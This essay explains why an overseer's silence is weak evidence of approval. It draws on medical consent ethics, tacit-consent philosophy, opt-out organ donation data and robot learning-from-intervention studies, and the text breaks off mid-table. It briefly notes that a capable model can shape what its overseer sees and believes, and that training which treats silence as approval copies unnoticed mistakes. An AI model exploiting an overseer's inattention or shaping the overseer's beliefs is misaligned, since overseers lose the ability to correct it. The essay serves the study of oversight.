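# Why absence of objection fails as an oversight signal against capable models

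## What valid consent requires, and how it differs from not objecting

If a surgeon explains an operation to a patient and answers her questions, and she agrees to have it, she has consented. A patient who says nothing as his operation begins may also have consented, but his silence does not show that he has, because he would be just as quiet if he were confused, too frightened to speak, or mistaken about what the surgeon was going to do. A user who says nothing while an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) deletes files or sends emails on the user's behalf is in much the same position as the silent patient.

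Medical ethics has a detailed account of what separates the two patients. Valid consent is agreement that makes an act permissible because the person had the capacity to decide, had the relevant information, understood it, chose voluntarily and signalled agreement. Non-objection means only that a person has not complained, refused or intervened. The difference matters for AI because many methods of supervising AI systems treat non-objection as approval. The overseer is the person or group whose reactions serve to approve, correct or stop an AI system. A model is capable, in the sense used here, if the overseer cannot fully check its work with the time, information and skill available. Whether a model is capable therefore depends partly on the overseer. A novice may have to trust a program that an experienced engineer could read through in ten minutes.

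### The five elements of valid consent

Bioethicists usually divide valid consent into five elements, each necessary and together sufficient. *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013) lists them: the person must have the capacity to consent, someone must disclose the relevant information to her, she must understand the act well enough, her decision must be voluntary, and she must give some token of her agreement. A patient can stay silent when any of these is missing.

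Capacity is the ability to make the decision. A woman with dementia may forget what a doctor told her about the risks and benefits of a procedure before she can weigh them. If she lies quietly while the doctor carries it out, her calm is not evidence that she decided to have it.

Disclosure means giving a person the facts that bear on the decision. In 1963 three researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients to find out how quickly a weakened body would reject them. The physician who handled most of the consent conversations described the injection as a skin test for immunity or resistance, and said that a lump would form and disappear within a few weeks. The researchers thought the word "cancer" would cause needless alarm. Nobody told the patients that the cells were cancerous or that the procedure was an experiment,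 so a patient who believed the physician had no reason to object.

Bromwich and Millum imagine two drug trials. In the first, the researcher knows of risks A and B, mentions both, and warns that there may be others. In the second, the researcher says the same thing but also knows of risk C. The two participants understand the same things and agree in the same way, but Bromwich and Millum argue that only the first gives valid consent, because the second researcher withheld a known risk. An observer could tell the trials apart only by finding out what the researchers knew.

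A person may fail to understand what she has been told, even after full disclosure. Many people who join placebo-controlled trials do not realize that they may never receive the treatment under study. Researchers call a common form of this mistake the therapeutic misconception, in which a participant believes that procedures done for the research are part of her own care. She raises no objection to an extra blood test because she assumes that her doctors need it to treat her. Philosophers dispute how much a participant must understand, and Bromwich and Millum think that a fair opportunity to understand is often enough.

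Consent is most clearly involuntary when it is given under threat. Suppose a physician tells a patient that she will stop treating him unless he enrols in her study, and he enrols without objecting. Manipulation, which steers a person's judgement by means other than good reasons or accurate information, can make a decision involuntary without any threat. Milder pressures also keep people silent. The US Department of Health and Human Services' guidance for researchers, *Informed Consent FAQs*, describes patients who feel obliged to join a study because their own physician is running it.

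The last element is the token, an outward sign of agreement. Suppose a doctor notices a suspicious mole on a patient's neck and, without asking, presses a swab of liquid nitrogen against it. The patient is too surprised to speak. He may know about moles, and he may have wanted this one gone, but the doctor has still trespassed on his body, because he never gave her permission. In medicine, a patient has to express willingness somehow, not just feel it.

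Not objecting can at best supply this token of consent, since in the right setting a patient can agree by staying silent. But valid consent also requires that she have capacity, be told what the doctor knows, understand it and be free from pressure. Not objecting brings about none of these four conditions, so someone still has to check them even when silence is a good sign of agreement.

A binding refusal requires less understanding than valid consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a competent adult who turns down a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact. His decision is uninformed and therefore not autonomous, but current practice still forbids doctors to operate on him against his will. The same misunderstanding would have made his consent invalid. A person who lacks the facts can therefore block an act but not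 authorise it, and while he stays silent he has done neither.

### The American rule on "mere failure to object"

Physicians did not always think they needed consent of this kind. One ancient Hippocratic text told them to "conceal most things from the patient". The modern requirement owes much to the Nuremberg Code, a set of principles for experiments on human beings that an American military tribunal issued in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. The Code states that "the voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential" and requires that the subject know and understand enough to make an enlightened decision.

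In the 1970s a new justification for the requirement became prominent. Bioethicists such as Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress based it on autonomy, meaning a person's freedom to act on a plan she has chosen. In 1974 the US Congress set up a National Commission to propose rules for research on human subjects, and Beauchamp worked on its staff. The Commission also had to consider people who cannot give full consent, and that work produced the clearest official statement about silence.

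*Research Involving Children* (1977), a report by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, reserves the word "consent" for what a person may do on their own authority. A parent who agrees on a child's behalf gives "permission", and a child who agrees gives "assent", which is affirmative agreement without the legal force of consent. The Commission wanted researchers to obtain assent from children aged seven and over. It also wanted an objection from a child of any age to be binding, unless the research offered that child an important direct benefit available nowhere else.

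In its *Proposed Regulations on Research Involving Children* (1978), the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare adopted the idea of assent but did not make a child's objection binding. Officials explained that asking for assent from children able to give it was a more "consistent and positive approach". Unlike a veto, a duty to ask also protects the child who would have kept quiet. The proposal also defined assent, because members of the public had interpreted the term differently, and several thought it meant a signature on a form.

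That definition is now section 46.402(b) of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, within the Department of Health and Human Services' *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research*. The section defines assent as a child's affirmative agreement to take part in research and adds, "Mere failure to object should not, absent affirmative agreement, be construed as assent." The 1978 draft had ended with the words "construed as consent". The final wording has more effect, because a child cannot give legal consent in any case and the draft therefore ruled out something that was already impossible.

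Officials gave no reason for the sentence when they made it law. The Department of Health and Human Services' notice, *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects In Research* (1983), records only that the department received five comments on the definitions of assent and permission, none of which called for a major change. The nearest thing to a reason is in a companion proposal about patients in mental institutions, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Proposed Regulations on Research Involving Those Institutionalized as Mentally Disabled* (1978). Some members of the public had doubted that "no objection" was an adequate test for such patients, because life in an institution or a lack of practice in making decisions might deprive them of any real opportunity to object. The department replied that a mere failure to object is not assent. It said that to assent,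 a patient must hear what the researchers will do, choose on that basis, communicate the choice unambiguously and know that she can withdraw.

The same worry probably lies behind the rule for children, though this is an inference from the drafting history. One department drafted both texts within four months, in nearly the same words, and promised to make them consistent before issuing either. But the government never adopted the proposal about institutions, according to the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a later federal body.

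Neither the Commission nor the department completely ruled out relying on a patient's silence. The Commission's recommendations on institutionalised patients, printed as the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Research Involving Those Institutionalized as Mentally Infirm* (1978), let absence of objection suffice when a patient could not even assent, the research concerned the patient's own condition, and the risk was no greater than that of daily life or a routine examination. At higher risk, a guardian or a court had to give permission. The department's stricter version required a legal representative's consent even at minimal risk. For riskier or more doubtful cases, the Commission also proposed an independent "consent auditor" to watch the process and determine whether each patient was consenting, assenting or objecting. In judging whether a patient could assent, the auditor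 was to consider how long she had lived in the institution and how much opportunity she had had to make choices there.

The rule for children has exceptions too. A review board, the committee that must approve research on human subjects, can let a study proceed without assent if the children are too young or too ill to consult, or if the study offers them an important benefit they could not get elsewhere. Even then, researchers may not treat a child's silence as agreement.

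### Express, tacit, presumed and hypothetical consent

Writers on consent use four terms that are easy to confuse. Express consent is given in words or by a clear sign such as a signature or a nod. Tacit consent is also actual consent, but the person gives it through silence or inaction in a setting where people understand that to mean consent. Presumed consent means treating someone as willing when they have done nothing to express consent. Hypothetical consent is a claim about what a person would agree to if asked and able to answer.

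The standard example of tacit consent is a patient who holds still for an injection. She can see the nurse approaching with a syringe, knows what it is for, could pull her arm away or ask a question, and knows that the nurse will take her stillness as a go-ahead. By convention, her failure to protest is a way of agreeing. Some countries also take organs from the dead unless they opted out. Someone there who never registered a refusal may not have heard of the register, or may have meant to sign it and put it off. If no shared convention gives his inaction a meaning, he has expressed nothing by it, and officials who call him a consenting donor are attributing to him a decision that he may never have made. The two cases differ in whether the person could knowingly use inaction, in that setting, to say yes.

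American research rules draw a similar line. According to the Department of Health and Human Services, a researcher may mail out a questionnaire with a note explaining that anyone who returns it agrees to take part, provided that a review board has approved the shortened procedure. Returning the questionnaire is an act, and people can read in the note that it means consent. School researchers sometimes ask parents to return a form only if they do not want their child to participate, which some investigators call "passive consent". The department says that this opt-out procedure does not meet the requirement to obtain parental permission. A review board may waive the requirement in some circumstances, and it may still insist that parents get a chance to refuse, but the study then proceeds under a waiver rather than with the parents' permission.

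Critics call presumed consent a fiction, while defenders of opt-out policies reply that patients remain in charge where opting out is easy. Part of the dispute comes from an ambiguity described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. "Presumably he consented" is a claim about something the person did, and a missing refusal form is poor evidence for it. "Presumably he would have consented" is a claim about hypothetical consent, which can be reasonable. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious stranger after an accident, since most people would want the treatment and nothing suggests that this person is different. The claim rests on what people generally want, and the stranger's silence adds no support.

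An opt-out policy may also be right for reasons unrelated to consent. Transplants greatly benefit the people who receive them, and taking organs after death arguably does the donor little harm. Someone who defends the policy on that ground doesn't need to claim that the donors agreed.

### Why consent matters

Whether silence can substitute for consent depends on what consent is for, and the literature gives several answers. The simplest is that consent protects patients. They usually know their own good best and care about it most, so being able to refuse shields them from careless or overconfident doctors. A second answer is autonomy, the view that the decision belongs to the patient even when it is bad for her health. Unlike protection, this explains why doctors must respect a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion and may die as a result. Critics of the autonomy view point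 to a surgeon who tries out an experimental procedure on an anaesthetised patient. The surgeon gravely wrongs the patient without preventing anything she was trying to do. A third answer is that consent requirements prevent abuse, such as deceit, coercion and exploitation. Bromwich and Millum's account of disclosure belongs here, since they treat withheld information as a kind of fraud. On this view it is harder to explain why an honest doctor should try again when a patient has misunderstood a good explanation. A fourth answer is that consent preserves trust, because people will avoid doctors and research if they expect to be treated without their agreement. That seems to leave out the wrong done to a patient who never discovers what happened to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three further rationales: a person's ownership of her own body, freedom from other people's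 arbitrary control, and personal integrity.

These rationales lead to different conclusions about silence. Imagine a clinic where patients almost always speak up when a treatment is about to harm them. Someone who cares only about preventing harm could reasonably rely on silence there. A defender of autonomy would not be satisfied, because a patient who would have complained about harm has not thereby decided to have the treatment. Someone worried about abuse would ask how the silence came about, and would give it no weight if the doctors had lied to get it. With an AI system, the overseer's approval serves mainly to catch bad behaviour, so protection is the natural starting point. On that rationale, the value of silence depends largely on how often the overseer would have objected if something had been wrong. The concern about abuse also applies wherever the model influences what the overseer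 sees and believes.

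## When silence can count as consent

People often agree to things by saying nothing, and committees settle much of their routine business this way. Philosophers who defend silence as a form of consent start from such cases and ask why the silence counts. Their answers show that many conditions must be met before a person's silence amounts to agreement.

### The board meeting

The political philosopher A. John Simmons gave the standard example in a 1976 article and revised his discussion of it in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). At the end of a company board meeting, Chairman Jones announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday, and that attendance will be mandatory. He asks whether there are any objections, and the members stay silent. According to Simmons, they have consented, which gives the chairman a right to move the meeting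 that he did not have before and obliges the members to attend on Tuesday.

Consent given by silence is called tacit consent, and Simmons considers it as binding as spoken consent. To consent, in his sense, is to give someone else a right to act where normally only you are free to act. Nobody can do that by accident or under a direct threat of violence, so he sets five conditions that a silence must meet to count as consent.

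| Condition | How the board meeting meets it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows that consent is at issue | The chairman states the change and asks for objections | A member is asleep or does not hear |
| There is a reasonable period for dissent, and the person knows how to dissent | The chairman waits for an answer, and members know they can speak up | A new member does not know the board's procedure |
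| It is clear when the period ends | The chairman closes the meeting | A member thinks she can still object by email the next day |
| Dissenting is reasonably easy | A word is enough | By tradition, members may object only by turning a perfect back handspring |
| Dissenting does not have extremely bad consequences | An objector risks the chairman's annoyance at most | The chairman is also the local magistrate, and he dismisses and imprisons objectors |

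Simmons invented the handspring and magistrate examples. He also imagines a chairman who asks objectors to show their dissent by cutting off an arm at the elbow, which violates the last two conditions. The original meeting meets all five conditions, though Simmons admits that its deadline is rather loose.

The conditions about awareness, procedure and deadline exclude silence caused by misunderstanding. The condition that objecting be easy excludes silence from people who cannot object. The condition about consequences excludes silence caused by fear. Simmons expects some resistance to this last condition, because one could say that a terrified board member does consent but that her consent does not bind her. He thinks the wording matters little, since she acquires no obligation either way. A member who is merely nervous about speaking to Jones, or worried that Jones will not give him a lift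 to the station afterwards, still consents by keeping quiet.

Simmons was mainly arguing against John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, who held that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or just travels on its highways has tacitly consented to its government. Locke's traveller may not know that he is consenting to anything. Simmons concludes that living in a modern state fails nearly all the tests for tacit consent, so his account of why silence can count as consent in a boardroom gives very little support to the claim that residents have consented to their government.

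The condition that a person must intend to consent may be too strict. In *Unintentional Consent*, Terence Rajivan Edward changes the example so that one member daydreams while the chairman speaks clearly. When the member later complains, his colleagues tell him that he did not object and now has to come. Edward finds nothing odd in that reply, and thinks the daydreamer consented without intending to. People still need protection against obligations they never meant to take on, but Edward thinks they can get it from a rule that a person consents only if he is responsible for giving the sign of consent. The daydreamer is responsible because he could have listened. Edward adds that members might agree, on joining the board, that silence after a clear proposal will count as consent whatever they intend.

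It is hard to say whether the daydreamer has really consented or has only lost the right to complain. Either conclusion depends on the chairman having spoken clearly. If he had mumbled, the daydreamer would not be to blame for missing the proposal, and the argument from responsibility would fail.

### Di Nucci's view: access to dissent

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci gives the most thorough defence of silence as consent in *Consent ain't anything*. Most writers treat consent as either an attitude of approval or an action, and he rejects both views. He argues that approval is not enough, partly because other people cannot see it and partly because it may result from manipulation. For example, a party needs citizens to vote for it, not just like it, before it can take office.

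Consent does not require approval either. Di Nucci describes people who he thinks consent to something without having any opinion of it. A man lets a plumber repair his boiler without knowing what the plumber is doing to it. A parent watching football half hears where a teenage daughter is going, with whom and in what clothes. The parent forms no view of her plans but would speak up if something sounded wrong. A passenger who has had plenty of time to choose between two roads cannot decide and lets the driver pick.

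On Di Nucci's account, a person who had access to dissent and did not dissent has consented, and nobody needs to find out what she was thinking. Simmons wanted silence to express an intention, whereas Di Nucci counts anyone who could have objected and did not as having intentionally refrained.

Di Nucci describes three kinds of requirement for access, using a new organ donation law as his example. The person must be capable of dissenting, which includes being able to read. The authorities must have made a reasonable effort to inform her and must not have hidden the opt-out form. A reasonable time must have passed since the law changed and since the effort to inform her. He does not mean the list to be complete. Violence, fear and poverty can also take away access, so a bride who says "yes" under threat has not consented even if she knows every relevant fact. He also allows the standard to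 vary with the setting, and suggests that consent to a country's laws may require much less than consent to a serious medical procedure.

Di Nucci claims his account has another advantage, because silence in these conditions shows how much a person's preferences matter to her. If she could easily have objected and did not, she evidently did not mind enough to do so.

Di Nucci's best example is the parent who overhears a daughter talking in the next room, because the parent does exercise a kind of control. The parent would object on hearing something wrong. But this control works only if what the daughter says is accurate. If she says she is going to a friend's house and goes to a nightclub, the parent has heard nothing to object to, and by Di Nucci's own requirements it is doubtful that the parent had access to dissent.

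The plumber's customer is in a weaker position. He can tell the plumber to stop at any moment, but he doesn't know when he should, because he cannot tell a good repair from a bad one. Di Nucci uses the case only to show that people can consent to things they have no attitude towards, and he recognises that this consent has a limit, since a plumber will normally ask again before a complicated or costly repair. The customer relies on the plumber to do so. His silence is reasonable because plumbers are mostly honest and competent, but an onlooker can learn almost nothing from it about the state of the boiler.

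### Is failing to opt out an act of consent?

Opt-out organ donation applies these ideas to whole populations. In *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, the political theorist Ben Saunders (2012) agrees with critics of opt-out laws that nobody can presume consent. He argues that consent is an action, so a person has either consented or not, whatever she feels about donation. But he thinks that, under the right background conditions, people who don't opt out have actually consented by staying silent, so the state doesn't need to guess their wishes.

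The background conditions resemble Simmons's. The state must have made clear that it will treat silence as consent, and opting out must not be unreasonably burdensome.

Di Nucci objects with a story about two women in Vienna. One evening, Anna and Lena each read in the newspaper that Austria has just introduced an opt-out system. The article includes a coupon for opting out. Anna finds the statistics convincing and decides to stay in. Lena is impressed too, but she is unsure whether the system is fair and wants to read more about it. Both die in a car crash the next morning. Outwardly they behaved the same way, but only Anna made a decision. If consent has to be intentional, officials can tell the two women apart only by guessing what each was thinking, so they are still presuming consent.

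Saunders can avoid this by holding that intentions are irrelevant and that both women consented. Di Nucci thinks that is a mistake about what it means to act. He concludes that neither woman consented, because neither had had enough time after getting the news. He admits that this may seem strange in Anna's case. His view is more awkward in a slower version of the story, where both women live for another year and receive several letters about the law, and Lena keeps meaning to read more but never does. His formula implies that Lena has now consented, although she is as undecided as she was on the first evening.

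De Wispelaere (2012), in *Tacitly opting out of organ donation*, looks for a middle position. He suggests that a consent procedure need not reveal each person's intention but should be "minimally approval-tracking", meaning that the chance of the consenting act matching what the person wants should pass some threshold, such as 50%. Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out donation and tacit consent*, answers that this requirement is not obviously necessary and that opt-out schemes can satisfy it anyway. They probably can, because 50% is a very low threshold. A scheme could meet it even if nearly half of the people it counted as donors were unwilling.

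Douglas MacKay raises a different objection in *Opt-out and consent*. He accepts that silence can be valid consent, but only from someone who understands that her silence will count as consent. He describes Peter, a 45-year-old Austrian who saw some of the government's advertisements but did not follow them closely enough to realise that he counts as a donor. An accident leaves him brain dead, nobody can say what he would have wanted, and the doctors take his organs. Saunders had already argued that a few such cases do not undermine the system, since ignorance of the law is no excuse. MacKay replies that this principle clears the doctors of breaking the law but does not show that Peter authorised them to take his organs.

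In *Understanding (and) consent*, Saunders (2016) responds by rejecting the claim that a person who does not understand has not consented at all. He says there is no natural act of consent, so a state may decide which acts count, and failing to register an objection can be one of them. He also questions the separate claim that consent without understanding exists but is invalid, although he still regards widespread public awareness as a condition of validity.

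Like Edward's daydreamer, Peter was told but didn't listen. But following the discussion is part of a board member's job, and Peter had no similar duty to study government advertisements. Di Nucci suggests that a person's own death may be too private a matter for the state to make her think about it. Peter also stood to lose much more than a free Tuesday morning. For these reasons MacKay seems to have the stronger argument, at least when the point of asking is to get each individual's authorisation.

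### Defending opt-out without actual consent

The philosopher Michael Gill (2004), in *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation*, compares the mistake of removing organs from someone who did not want to donate with the mistake of leaving organs in the body of someone who did. Gill considers the two equally bad and thinks an opt-out policy would produce fewer mistakes overall than the American opt-in system.

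MacKay sets out two ways of respecting autonomy. One forbids touching a person's body without her explicit permission, and the other requires treating her body as she wished. Gill accepts the first rule for competent patients, but he thinks it makes no sense for the brain-dead, because somebody has to do something with their bodies. He prefers the second rule for them. Since most people would like to be donors, assuming they are willing follows more people's wishes than assuming they are not.

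MacKay replies that Gill considers the question too late. By the time doctors need the organs they can no longer ask the donor, but a registration policy deals with people who are alive and able to answer. As a comparison, MacKay describes a surgeon, Dr Herrera, whose patient Kim may need a blood transfusion while unconscious. Some people in the area are Jehovah's Witnesses, and Herrera does not know whether Kim is one. He ought to ask her before the operation instead of working out later what most patients would want. MacKay thinks there is a duty to ask in advance when asking is not unreasonably burdensome, when the decision may really arise, and when people are likely to care about it, and organ donation meets all three conditions.

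He argues that opt-out laws do not fully respect autonomy, but he does not conclude that they are wrong, since the lives they save may matter more. Gill's argument, like the case for treating an unconscious stranger, rests on what most people want, so silence adds nothing to either.

In 2010, Saunders had based an earlier argument on "normative consent", an idea from the political philosopher David Estlund. In Estlund's example, a flight attendant tells the uninjured passengers after a plane crash that they can save the others if they do what she says. One passenger refuses. Estlund argues that because the passenger ought to agree, his refusal is void, and he has the same obligation as if he had agreed. Saunders applied this to organ donation. He argued that most people ought to consent, because donation burdens the dead very little and can save lives. When they fail to consent, he argued,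 doctors may treat them as if they had, although anyone may still opt out, even for a bad reason.

Neil Manson, in *Normative Consent Is Not Consent*, argues that normative consent cannot work as a theory of consent. If doctors need consent before taking organs, they do not have it just because people would be wrong to refuse. Similarly, someone may be wrong to refuse a poor neighbour the use of things she hardly needs, but he still may not use them without her permission. If people are instead so strongly obliged to consent that they are not free to refuse, asking them is pointless, and it is hard to explain why they may opt out.

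Manson finds only one coherent version, in which doctors may take organs without anyone's consent but each person has the power to forbid it. He sees something important in that idea, but consent has almost no part in it. A silent person has not used her veto. Anyone who favours this arrangement has to defend the doctors' original permission on its merits, because the silence doesn't create it.

### How much defaults explain

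How often people stay silent for reasons other than agreement is partly an empirical question. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) compared effective consent rates, meaning the share of people each system counts as willing organ donors, in eleven European countries. Rates ranged from 4.25% to 27.5% (the Netherlands) in the four opt-in countries, and from 85.9% (Sweden) to 99.98% in the seven opt-out countries.

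The difference between Sweden and the Netherlands is about 58 percentage points. Swedes are unlikely to be that much keener on donation than the Dutch. If the two populations had similar attitudes, more than half of the people in either country would count as donors under one default and non-donors under the other, without changing their minds. Their inaction would not show whether they wanted to donate.

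Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment, in which 42% of respondents became donors when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. These results give some support to defenders of opt-out laws, because silence under the opt-out default came close to the answer people gave when they had to choose. Silence was much more misleading under the opt-in default, where 58% remained non-donors, although only 21% refused when there was no default. Britain showed a similar pattern under its old opt-in law. Manson reports that 25% of the population had registered, while estimates of the share willing to donate ran from 65% to 90%.

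But the people in the experiment, much like those at the board meeting, saw the question and could change their answer with almost no effort. The experiment gives little reason to think that the silence of a citizen who has never heard of the opt-out register would match her wishes so closely.

People who stay silent may also have no settled wish that their silence could reflect. Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, argue that people form their decisions about organ donation when asked, so how the question is posed influences the result. In a 2005 BBC survey that Manson cites, 45% of respondents said they had not opted in because they "hadn't really thought about it".

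Defaults also raise a problem about voluntariness. MacKay and Robinson (2016) argue in *The Ethics of Organ Donor Registration Policies* that taking advantage of people's cognitive biases is disrespectful because it bypasses their capacity to reason. They think the same objection applies to opt-in laws, and that requiring everyone to choose may respect autonomy better, although it is coercive.

None of this shows that opt-out laws fail to achieve their aims, but a high rate of effective consent does not guarantee more transplants. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of the evidence, describes presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the health services that recover and transplant organs.

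### Whether people know about the law

Silence can count as consent only if people know that it does. MacKay cites a Eurobarometer survey from before 2015 in which only 28% of Europeans knew their own country's rules on donation and transplantation. In countries with opt-out laws, the figures were 19% in Austria, 21% in Spain and 33% in Sweden. Sweden's system counted about 86% of people as consenting, so even if every Swede who knew the rules was content to donate, roughly 53% of the population counted as donors without knowing the rules. This estimate is rough because the two surveys date from different years, and a person could fail a general question about the rules and still know how to opt out.

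More recent changes have not removed the worry. Saunders (2023), in *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent*, takes seriously the argument that the coronavirus pandemic kept many people from noticing England's switch to an opt-out law in May 2020. If so, he says, the switch may have been problematic, but he blames the timing rather than the idea of an opt-out law. The Netherlands, an opt-in country in Johnson and Goldstein's comparison, has since introduced a system of writing to every individual.

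Saunders would like other countries to do something similar. Each person would receive a letter with information about donation and a form. Those willing to donate could ignore the form, and anyone unwilling would return it. He compares this with mandated choice, a policy that requires everyone to answer yes or no. He points out that a compulsory answer is not necessarily an informed one, since people often tick boxes about website cookies without reading what they are accepting. If a letter can inform people well enough to make a compulsory "yes" valid, it should also inform them well enough to make silence valid.

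This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an active answer must be informed, but it is a less convincing defence of silence. Saunders accepts that a returned form at least shows that the letter arrived and somebody noticed it. When no form comes back, the letter may never have been opened. MacKay also doubts that any public campaign can reach everyone. His example is the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, which President Obama and various celebrities advertised heavily. In a later poll, only 56% of uninsured Americans knew that the law had created insurance marketplaces, though it was meant to help them.

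The philosophers who think silence can be consent agree on many of the conditions. Simmons requires the person to know what is at issue and to be able to object without great difficulty or danger. Di Nucci does not require a mental act of agreeing, but does require information, time and a real chance to say no. Saunders requires clear communication and an easy way to opt out, and MacKay, who is more sceptical, adds that the message must have reached the person. They disagree about people like Peter, who had a fair chance to learn that his silence would count and did not take it. But if a government changed the law and told nobody, none of them would say that its citizens had consented.

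## Oversight schemes that read silence as approval

Someone who supervises a robot for an hour may correct it a dozen times and otherwise do nothing. Engineers would like the robot to learn from the periods without corrections too, since they make up most of the data and recording them takes no extra effort. To use them, engineers have to make an assumption about why the person did nothing. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions against how people actually behave, and some were wrong.

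### Robots that learn from interventions

A robot can learn a task by copying an expert's demonstrations, but its small errors add up and carry it into situations the expert never demonstrated. One remedy is to let the robot act while the expert watches and takes over when necessary. An early method of this kind, HG-DAgger, trained the robot only on what the expert did while in control. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, argue that a robot trained this way learns to recover from bad situations but not to avoid them. They wanted it to learn from the expert's inaction as well.

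Spencer and colleagues give the example of a driver supervising a self-driving rally car. She leaves the car alone while it stays on the track, takes over as soon as it starts to skid off, and hands back control once it has recovered. They assume that she regards certain actions in certain situations as good enough. She doesn't intervene while the car keeps to these, even if she would have driven differently, but takes over as soon as it does anything else.

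The method labels the car's actions good enough until shortly before the expert takes over, labels the last stretch before the takeover bad, and treats the expert's own driving as an example to copy. From these labels the car learns a function Q(s, a) that assigns a penalty to each action a in each situation s. Training pushes the penalty below a fixed threshold for good-enough actions and above it for bad ones, and makes the penalty for the expert's action lower than for the alternatives. The car then picks the action with the lowest penalty. In driving experiments, it learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control.

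Labelling the last stretch as bad allows for an expert who reacts late, but the method doesn't allow for one who never reacts. If she misses a mistake, it enters the data with the same label as good driving. With a car on a track the risk is small, because a skilled driver can see at once that something has gone wrong. Spencer and colleagues also take her silence to mean only that an action was acceptable, not that it was the best one available.

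Two methods for training robots, IWR and Sirius, rely more heavily on what the robot does when nobody objects. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) introduced IWR, which starts from the idea that people tend to take over when a robot arm has trouble entering a difficult step of a task and give back control once the arm is through it. As Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) explain in *MILE*, both methods use a form of behavioural cloning, which trains a robot to reproduce the actions in a data set. The data include the robot's own actions from times when nobody intervened, and each method weights those actions by its own rule.

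When silence counts as approval, an action that nobody stopped becomes an example to copy. If a robot arm swings too close to a glass while the supervisor is looking elsewhere, training on that action makes the robot more likely to do it again. Giving the action a low weight would reduce this effect but not reverse it.

Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, MILE, models why a person chooses not to intervene, which they say none of the earlier methods does. In their example, a household robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass rather than plastic, because more is at stake, and if she expects the robot to hit it. She is less likely to step in if taking over is a lot of trouble.

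MILE combines these factors in one formula. It starts with the value of what the person would do herself, then subtracts the value of what she expects the robot to do and a number c for the effort of intervening. The standard normal distribution converts the result into the probability that she intervenes. If her own action would be better by 1 and intervening takes no effort (c = 0), she steps in about 84% of the time. If c is 2, she steps in about 16% of the time, although the robot is behaving no better.

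The formula uses the action the supervisor expects, because she usually has to decide whether to intervene before she sees what the robot will do. If she expects the robot to do as well as she would, and c is 2, she intervenes only about 2% of the time, however bad the robot's next action turns out to be. In this model, silence can just as easily reflect trust in the robot, or the effort of reaching for the controls, as a judgement that the robot did well.

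In simulations, MILE matched or beat the other methods, including IWR and Sirius, on all four tasks. But the simulated supervisors intervened according to MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage. Korkmaz and Bıyık also tested MILE on a real robot and in a study with human participants. These results do not establish whether people in general decide to intervene in the way the formula assumes.

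### When people actually intervene

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, as they supervised a simulated robot arm. Each person supervised three tasks while the robot was learning, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference system to estimate how good each situation and each action was.

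People tended to take over after the robot had stopped making progress, meaning that the estimated value of its situation had levelled off or fallen. This held for every participant and every task. The robot's actions looked almost as good at those moments as at others, whereas they should have looked worse if people were intervening because it had just chosen a bad action.

Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a simulated supervisor that reacts to poor progress, and tested how well it predicted interventions they had held back from the data. About 17.5% of the interventions it predicted happened, and it predicted 61% of those that occurred. A model that reacted to bad actions instead scored 11% and 45%, while random guessing scored about 8% on both. Progress is the better predictor, but much of what people did remains unexplained. The version that fitted best looked back nine steps and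 counted progress as stalled only if the estimated value had clearly dropped, so a robot that merely stood still for nine steps would not have counted as stalled.

Methods that treat silence as approval of each separate action can approve clumsy ones. A robot that does something clumsy while still getting closer to its goal will probably draw no reaction, so Spencer and colleagues' method would label the action good enough. That may not matter if the only aim is to get a can into a bin, but it matters more if the robot scratches the table on the way.

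The study was small, and all its participants supervised a robot in simulation. According to the appendix, they intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers had told them to do so, that instruction may partly explain why their interventions followed a lack of progress.

The interventions were not very reliable signs of a mistake either. Only 52% to 70% of the corrections were better than what the robot was about to do, and about 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from its goal. Q-OIL, the training method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, therefore treats a correction as a hint about what to try. It adds a small bonus to the robot's reward whenever a person steps in, and a separate signal shows whether the robot completed the task. Because of that signal, Q-OIL doesn't need to treat silence as approval, but it does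 need some other way to recognise success, which is easy when the task is putting a peg in a hole and much harder when it is writing a legal brief.

### How the meaning of silence varies between trainers

A supervisor who can only take over or do nothing has no way to praise the robot. When people can reward as well as punish, silence is more ambiguous. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and ignore the rest, so a dog that gets nothing has probably done something wrong, whereas silence from a trainer who only scolds suggests the dog has behaved acceptably.

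Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, looked for these habits in people training a cartoon dog. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran towards one of the four sides. The trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The researchers sorted the training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and to more than half of the incorrect ones. They ran the task first with volunteers and then with paid online workers, some of whom trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog.

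| Trainer's habit | Correct action | Incorrect action | What silence suggests | Volunteer sessions | Paid sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually a reward | Usually a punishment | Little either way | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Usually a reward | Usually nothing | The action was wrong | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually nothing | Usually a punishment | The action was right | 6 | 4 |
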